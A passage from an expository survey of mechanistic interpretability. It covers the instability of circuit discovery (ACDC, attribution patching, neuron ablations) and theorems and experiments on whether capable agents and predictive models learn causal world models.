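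This search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a removal. If two edges carry the same signal and the model needs only one, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average and scored the right name above the wrong one in 91% of sentences. But of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

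### Estimating all the edges at once

Testing every edge separately is slow. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects from gradients:

$$\text{estimated effect}=(o_s'-o_s)\cdot\nabla_{x_r}m$$

Here $\nabla_{x_r}m$ is the gradient of the logit difference $m$ with respect to the receiver's input. Two forward runs and one backward run give an estimate for every edge, and researchers keep the edges with the largest estimates.

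The formula assumes that the response to a tiny change also holds for a large one. Suppose a component's output $a$ is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the changed one, and the logit difference is $4a-a^2$. Patching cuts the logit difference from 4 to 0. But the gradient at $a=2$ is exactly zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. The full change is

$$m(a+\delta)-m(a)=\nabla m\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\delta+\dots$$

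where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives. In the example, the second term is −4, which accounts for the whole effect. A common refinement called EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Between $a=2$ and $a=0$ the gradient averages 2, which also gives −4.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error in attribution patching's estimates for heads and neurons by comparing them with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 18%. The estimate for one head in that model was too small by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 estimated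 heads would have missed it.

Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature that caused the error, and correcting with it gave errors above 750%. Computing the second-order term for the whole network reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the exception, IOI in Pythia-410M, the activations changed too much for a single correction, and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%, and to 3% for GPT-2 small. But on factual questions the five-step version still left errors of 32% to 64%, so real patching is still needed for any component that an explanation depends on.

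### Backup components

Real interventions have their own problem, because the rest of the model can compensate for them. The original IOI paper found backup name movers, heads that contribute little in a normal run but take over when someone ablates the main ones. Others have called this compensation the hydra effect.

Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head's contribution rises from 0 to 2 when the name mover is ablated. Ablating the name mover then lowers the logit difference by only 1. Ablating the backup alone has no effect, so a search that tests one component at a time will discard it. Ablating both lowers the logit difference by 3.

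Path patching can separate these effects. If researchers change only what the name mover sends directly to the output, the backup head still receives its original activations, so its output can't change. The measured effect is then 3, which is the name mover's direct contribution in the normal run. The ablation result of 1 instead measures how much the model would lose without the name mover.

### Attribution graphs

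The nodes in these circuits are whole heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), and each may do many things. *Attribution graphs*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, have more specific nodes. The researchers first build a *replacement model*, in which networks called transcoders imitate the MLP blocks. A transcoder has a very large number of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many of the features correspond to a recognisable idea.

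For one prompt, the researchers then fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original model, and add error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier features' activations, and an edge is one term in that sum. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, the edge has a value of 1.

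This calculation is exact within the replacement model, so it avoids the approximation error of EAP. But it describes only a substitute for the network, on one prompt. Features in the substitute may not match steps in the original, and the error terms may include computation that the graph doesn't show. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Supporting a claim about the original model therefore still requires an intervention in that model.

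### Different circuits for the same task

Exhaustive searches of tiny networks had found many circuits for a single behaviour. Chen and colleagues looked for multiple circuits for one behaviour in GPT-2 small by training a mask that keeps or deletes each edge. They set deleted edges to zero and required the remaining subgraph to do the task alone. After finding one subgraph, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

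For IOI, this gave subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in at least one of them. (This ratio, the Jaccard index, measures overlap in the rest of this section.) Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Eight other benchmark tasks also gave pairs of accurate subgraphs, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

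They conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active side by side in the normal model, but in their own control the two subgraphs don't behave like independent mechanisms. When they deleted the first subgraph and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though nearly all of the second subgraph was still there. The 96 edges that the subgraphs share may be essential, or the other remaining edges may interfere.

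Across 20 repeated searches with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every subgraph, whereas random selections would share none. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then reduced them to three, which form a single path from the input through the first MLP block to head 7 in layer 10 and on to the output. This path reached 86.7% accuracy.

This tiny circuit keeps only the edge into the head's values, so the head's queries and keys receive nothing from the sentence and its attention must be even across the tokens. Earlier IOI research found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit may therefore work because even attention lowers the repeated name's score twice, which favours the other name. In the full model, the head's attention can vary with the sentence, so the circuit's success alone may be weak evidence of what the head normally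 does.

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model left accuracy above 99%. But removing any two cut it to about 31%, as we would expect if the edges back each other up. Removing all three from the subgraphs found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52%, and when Chen and colleagues banned the three edges from the search, they found no subgraph with an accuracy above 80%. They found accurate subgraphs without these edges only after splitting the task by whether the repeated name comes first or second. Each half is easier than the full task because the right name is always in the same place, so a circuit can succeed by, for example, always picking the first name. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can do the full task without these edges.

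*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that circuits differ more in their edges than in what they compute. The researchers used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, and has to predict D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times in each of five conditions that differed mainly in how common the words were. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three runs for the same condition. Yet a circuit from one run did just as well on the test data from another.

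Edges that ACDC selected in only one condition raised accuracy almost as much in the other conditions as in that one. In every model except the smallest, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% of the full circuits' performance. The edges selected in all five recovered only 14% in the largest model. The shared part therefore consists of interchangeable routes that ACDC selected in most conditions, rather than a fixed set of essential edges.

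This could be a failure to detect differences, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the models used different components for the two tasks, and the same analysis detected this difference.

The study also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy. Researchers often keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A high score with this method supports the choice of components but not the individual edges.

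### Stability and specificity

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small on many individual inputs. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. They describe this as a low signal-to-noise ratio, but the average over many inputs can still be precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 inputs gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is enough to identify the strongest edges, but not to decide reliably which edges near the cut-off to include.

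They then redrew each dataset 100 times by sampling from it with replacement, so that some examples repeated and others dropped out. Circuits from these samples overlapped by 0.56 on average across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges with that overlap share about 72 edges. Rewording the prompts gave an overlap of 0.80. Changing the settings could lower the overlap further: on one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit from one variant of EAP-IG had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

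Some of these circuits were poor explanations. The IOI circuits for the same Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) got much more stable results with larger circuits. They studied whether a model expects a person or a thing next, comparing prompts such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". For each of four models, they added edges until the circuit restored 85% of the difference between the two prompts. This took 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the others. Random circuits of the same size restored almost nothing. Circuits from three different samples overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0.

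Punzo and colleagues also report that these circuits are necessary for the behaviour, which counts against the idea that any good circuit can be replaced by many others. They selected only examples that each model handled correctly with a clear margin, which probably contributed to this result. The circuits transferred unevenly to related tasks, so even a stable and necessary circuit needn't be a general mechanism for animacy.

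A necessary circuit may also be necessary for nearly everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example they selected the most important 10% of units, and they defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once for whole components and once for individual neurons in the MLP blocks. These are the results with EAP-IG:

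| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. Ablating the circuit for one task, such as addition, damaged a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, except for IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on the task. But most of the neurons that mattered changed from one example to the next.

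The choice of method made a large difference here too. EAP-IG and another attribution method found circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence of whether two tasks share an algorithm.

### Twelve neurons that carry a constant signal

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published an experiment on Qwen3-32B, which had answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons that it had found with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

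The random control shows that these neurons matter more than others, but not what they do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz shows how much that leaves open. The first experiment gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal hurt most and measured the answer margin, the score of the right option minus that of the wrong one:

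| Intervention on 12 neurons | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set the selected neurons to zero | −27% |
| Set random neurons to zero | about 0 |
| Give the selected neurons their values from other questions | about 0 to +1% |

The selected neurons passed the usual checks. Their individual effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing them cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But if they carried information about Paris, replacing their values with those from a question about another city should have disturbed the answer. It didn't, even when the other question had a different correct option. The neurons' values were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zeroing the neurons removes a constant signal that later layers evidently need, so the drop in margin doesn't show that the neurons carry information about Paris.

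### Separate groups that each flip the answer

Yavuz's second experiment used questions that chain two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the one-step question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the two-step question, and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba". Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 10 or 11 such chains correctly enough to test.

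The patch flipped the preferred answer in 28 of the 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could try them all. On the Lion King chain, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each flipped the answer.

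Simple addition can produce this result even without two separate mechanisms. Suppose "Scar" leads by 2 and patching any one of four neurons cuts the lead by 1.2. Patching any two flips the answer, so the four neurons form two separate pairs that are each sufficient. If the lead were 4, flipping the answer would require patching all four, and they would look like a single indispensable unit. Yavuz's data fit this account. The effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original lead was below 4, compared with 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

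A further control tested whether the neurons specifically carry the intermediate answer. Patching in values from a different two-step question, unrelated to Simba, still removed 85% to 92% of the lead in the median case, so much of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than from information about Simba. But the patch from the matching one-step question also raised the score for the intermediate answer, and the same neurons had little effect when Yavuz used them on other chains. These neurons therefore carry something that depends on the question, unlike those in the capital-city experiment.

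### What a validated edge supports

A successful patch supports a claim only about the model, inputs and intervention tested. Zeroing the capital-city neurons affects the answer, but swapping in values from other questions does not, so a claim that these neurons affect the answer must specify the intervention. A claim about an edge needs the same qualifications, along with a test of that particular connection rather than the components at its ends.

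Passing a patching test doesn't make a circuit edge a claim about the world. After the patch, the model answers "Simba", but Scar is still the killer in the film. The model's answer has to be checked against the film, because a model trained on texts in which another character was the killer could pass the same test and still give a wrong answer.

If further experiments showed that the model does go from Simba to Scar, the arrow would describe the order in which the model looks up facts. It wouldn't mean that Simba makes Scar a killer. If anything, the influence in the story runs the other way, since the murder leads to Simba's exile. A causal claim about the story would need evidence that the model's internal variables stand for these events, which patching neurons can help provide. It would also need knowledge of how the plot would change if one of the events were different, and patching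 can't help with that.

### Stating and certifying the claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state such limits. They propose that each paper state in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that justifies the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. For IOI, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, that patching doesn't activate parallel ones, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

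Lin and Liu's audit of ten papers found no section devoted to such assumptions, and eight of the ten at least partly treated a good score, such as faithfulness, as if it established the causal claim. They also report no such section in a larger set of 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have seen one in the main text. Lin and Liu write that the original IOI researchers never addressed parallel pathways, which is hard to reconcile with the backup heads those researchers reported. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because the capital-city experiment alone is a good argument for stating which intervention a claim refers to.

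Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns part of this into a statistical procedure. Researchers first declare which inputs $X$ and interventions $I$ they will sample from, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The claim is then about the average

$$\theta=\mathbb{E}\left[Y(X,I)\right]$$

and comes with a margin of error. For a fixed sample, $n$ random tests give a margin of at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests.

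That guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which stay valid at every sample size at once. The simplest version has a wider margin, about 0.11 after the same 738 tests, but a version that adapts to the variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. Researchers can also concentrate their tests on suspected failures, as long as they reweight the results to match the distribution they declared.

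The certificate covers only the declared average. Swapping each variable with a probability of 10% gives a different quantity from swapping at 50%, and both can be certified. Researchers could also certify the effect of zeroing Yavuz's 12 neurons, to any precision, without learning that the neurons' signal is the same for every question.

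## What good predictions and decisions imply about causal knowledge

A model's performance might show that it has learned how the world works, which a successful patch can't show. An agent that keeps making good decisions however its environment changes would seem to need to know what depends on what. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two versions of this idea, but both proofs require far more than good predictions, and neither is about learned edges.

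### How decisions reveal a causal graph

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff, its utility, which depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, some of which the agent may not see. The decision doesn't affect those variables, so the setting covers medical diagnosis but not steering a robot. The paper also excludes tasks in which one policy is best whatever the environment is like.

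A distribution shift, in their sense, is an intervention on the environment. Besides fixing a variable's value, it can change the value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding 2 or swapping on and off. A shift can also be a lottery between such interventions. The agent knows which shift applies but can't practise under it. Its *regret* is the utility it loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

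$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

If the agent's regret is zero under every such shift, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, which have probability zero.

A small example shows how this works. A greenhouse has a fan and a roof vent. The fan runs half the time, and the vent is open 90% of the time when the fan is on and 30% when it is off. Either the fan controls the vent or the vent controls the fan. The agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether the vent is open. The table gives the probability that it is:

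| Shift | Fan controls vent | Vent controls fan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Switch the fan on | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Switch the fan off | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Without a shift, the best guess is "open" in both worlds. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so we couldn't tell which way the arrow points even if an agent could see the fan and performed perfectly. Switching the fan off reveals the direction, because "closed" is then the best guess only if the fan controls the vent.

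An observer can recover the probabilities themselves by randomizing between two interventions. Suppose someone turns the fan on with probability $q$ and otherwise shuts the vent by hand. The vent is then open with probability $0.9q$ in the first world and $0.6q$ in the second. A perfect agent changes its guess from "closed" to "open" when this probability passes one-half, which happens at about $q=0.56$ in the first world and $q=0.83$ in the second. The observer can vary $q$ to find where the guess changes, then divide 0.5 by that value to get 0.9 or 0.6. The proof repeats this step, starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and working back through their causes.

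We can recover only an approximate causal model from an imperfect agent. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may guess either way while the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. In the first world, it could switch anywhere from $q=0.50$ to $q=0.61$, so the recovered probability could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and that weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph.

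An agent that responds correctly to every intervention has the answers to a huge number of causal questions, including questions about variables it can't observe, so the theorem doesn't derive causation from association alone. The result is perhaps most useful for showing what training can't guarantee. If the training data don't determine whether the fan controls the vent, no training method can guarantee an agent that handles every shift, unless it adds an assumption that settles the question. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot in a factory.

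### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

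The policy of such an agent determines the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another. For $n>1$, the error of the estimate $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$|\hat{P}-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error bound is 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps, assuming a perfect agent and a true probability of 0.5. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best one, the goals need about twice as many steps for the same accuracy.

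The method again relies on switching points. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a version in which the agent must try an action $n$ times. Its first move commits it to a bet that the action will lead to a certain state either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. If the true probability is 30% and the agent has 100 attempts, a good agent will switch its bet when $k$ is about 30.

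Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals about the next step, its choices put no limits on any transition probability, even if it chooses perfectly. To choose between two buttons, for example, the agent has to know which one is more likely to open a door, but not how likely either is.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that requires a limit only on average regret and allows the agent to act randomly.

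Transition probabilities contain less information than a full causal graph. They describe what follows from an action, but they generally don't determine the arrows between variables that change in the same time step. If the fan and the vent affect each other within one step, a graph with an arrow from fan to vent and a graph with the reverse arrow can both fit the probabilities. Nayebi adds that the probabilities don't determine counterfactuals. If each of two buttons lights a lamp half the time, we can't infer from those probabilities whether a lamp that lit after one button would also have lit after the other.

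How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment also depends on what the agent can observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments, but notes that if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case nobody could recover them from its behaviour. Nayebi describes a similar limit that comes from the tasks, since an agent has to make only the distinctions they test.

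### Knowledge without a location

The proofs use only the agent's choices, so neither theorem implies that the recovered graph exists as attention weights or circuit edges, or that anyone could find it by looking inside the network. An agent could, for example, be an enormous table that lists the right guess for every shift. Someone could work out from the whole table whether the fan controls the vent, but no single entry would be an arrow from one to the other. A network with the same behaviour could spread the information over millions of weights.

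Richens and colleagues similarly state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Good performance therefore doesn't prove that an attention map shows true dependencies, and a network may have causal knowledge even if its attention map is wrong.

### Planets without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accurate prediction leads to knowledge of the mechanism, using planetary motion as an example. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

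A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

They then trained the model further on small amounts of data about forces. After seeing 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions of the force's strength. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

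$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

None of these results was Newton's law. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to a simple nearest-neighbour model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The cosines probably come from running a formula search on bad predictions, so they don't show that the network computes cosines. The comparison is also uneven, because the nearest-neighbour model received each planet's mass directly, while the transformer could barely infer it from the coordinates. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a far heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two force values from every test orbit in the training data.

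Missing information about the masses can't explain all the failures, though. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces in each orbit to the same maximum, which removes the effect of the masses. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose joint motion reveals both masses. Again, the search didn't find Newton's law.

The results for the board game Othello were more mixed. The pre-trained networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then gave random labels to boards and trained each network on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels when the boards differ. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second,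 while a transformer without pre-training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The pre-trained transformer was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This fits its training, which rewarded it for predicting moves and not for remembering the whole board. But pre-training had taught it something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to judge which colour had more pieces, it was 96% accurate, compared with 75% without pre-training.

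They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most results were poor. However, the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so the test doesn't show whether they could apply Newton's law when asked to.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

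*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the orbit model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. In the trained model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model can't compute accurate distances or forces.

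Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the model would learn to tolerate its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could see. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the orbit from its activations:

| Visible positions | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
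| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformer seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it is given 100 positions, and to compute a force when it is given only two. The model given 100 positions made better predictions, so choosing by accuracy would have meant picking the model further from Newton's law.

The result for two positions is less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration is approximately

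$$\frac{r_{t+1}-2r_t+r_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

where $r_t$ is its position at time $t$. A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two therefore has almost everything a linear probe needs to find the force. All the suns in this dataset also had the same mass, which made the problem easier. And Liu and colleagues relied on probes instead of adapting the model to predict forces, so they didn't show that it could use the force in a new task.

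### What the training required

An ellipse and a force law predict the same path for a single undisturbed planet, but different paths after an intervention. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, a planet on a circular orbit would fall to a third of its former distance before moving out again, and a model that continued the old circle would be badly wrong.

The simulated suns in Vafa and colleagues' data had different masses, but none changed during an orbit. The transformer had no actions to choose and no goals to reach. Its training never required the near-optimal behaviour across many interventions or long goals that the two theorems assume, so its failure doesn't contradict them. The failure does count against the simpler idea that a model that predicts well enough must have learned the mechanism.

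However, models can sometimes learn a physical law through prediction. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tests video models on scenes in which an object moves because its support moves. It counts a law as learned if the object's response obeys the law in new cases, whatever happens inside the model. The video model Wan, trained only on computer-generated lamps, made a lamp in a real photograph swing with the timing predicted by the equation of motion. Yet models could reproduce a law and still fail to infer an object's state from a single frame. A failed test like the one with forces may therefore mean that a model cannot infer the state, has not learned the law, or both.

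A model may have an accurate graph and perform robustly without the graph being the reason for its performance. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports on 1,240 models that learned from demonstrations by several agents. The researchers deliberately varied the agents' behaviour, which acted as a mild intervention. Models with better graphs did better when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways, but this link disappeared among models whose training data had the same amount of variation. A model without a graph did as well on the same data. The variation was a common cause of the better graphs and the better performance, so the performance wasn't evidence that the models relied on their graphs.
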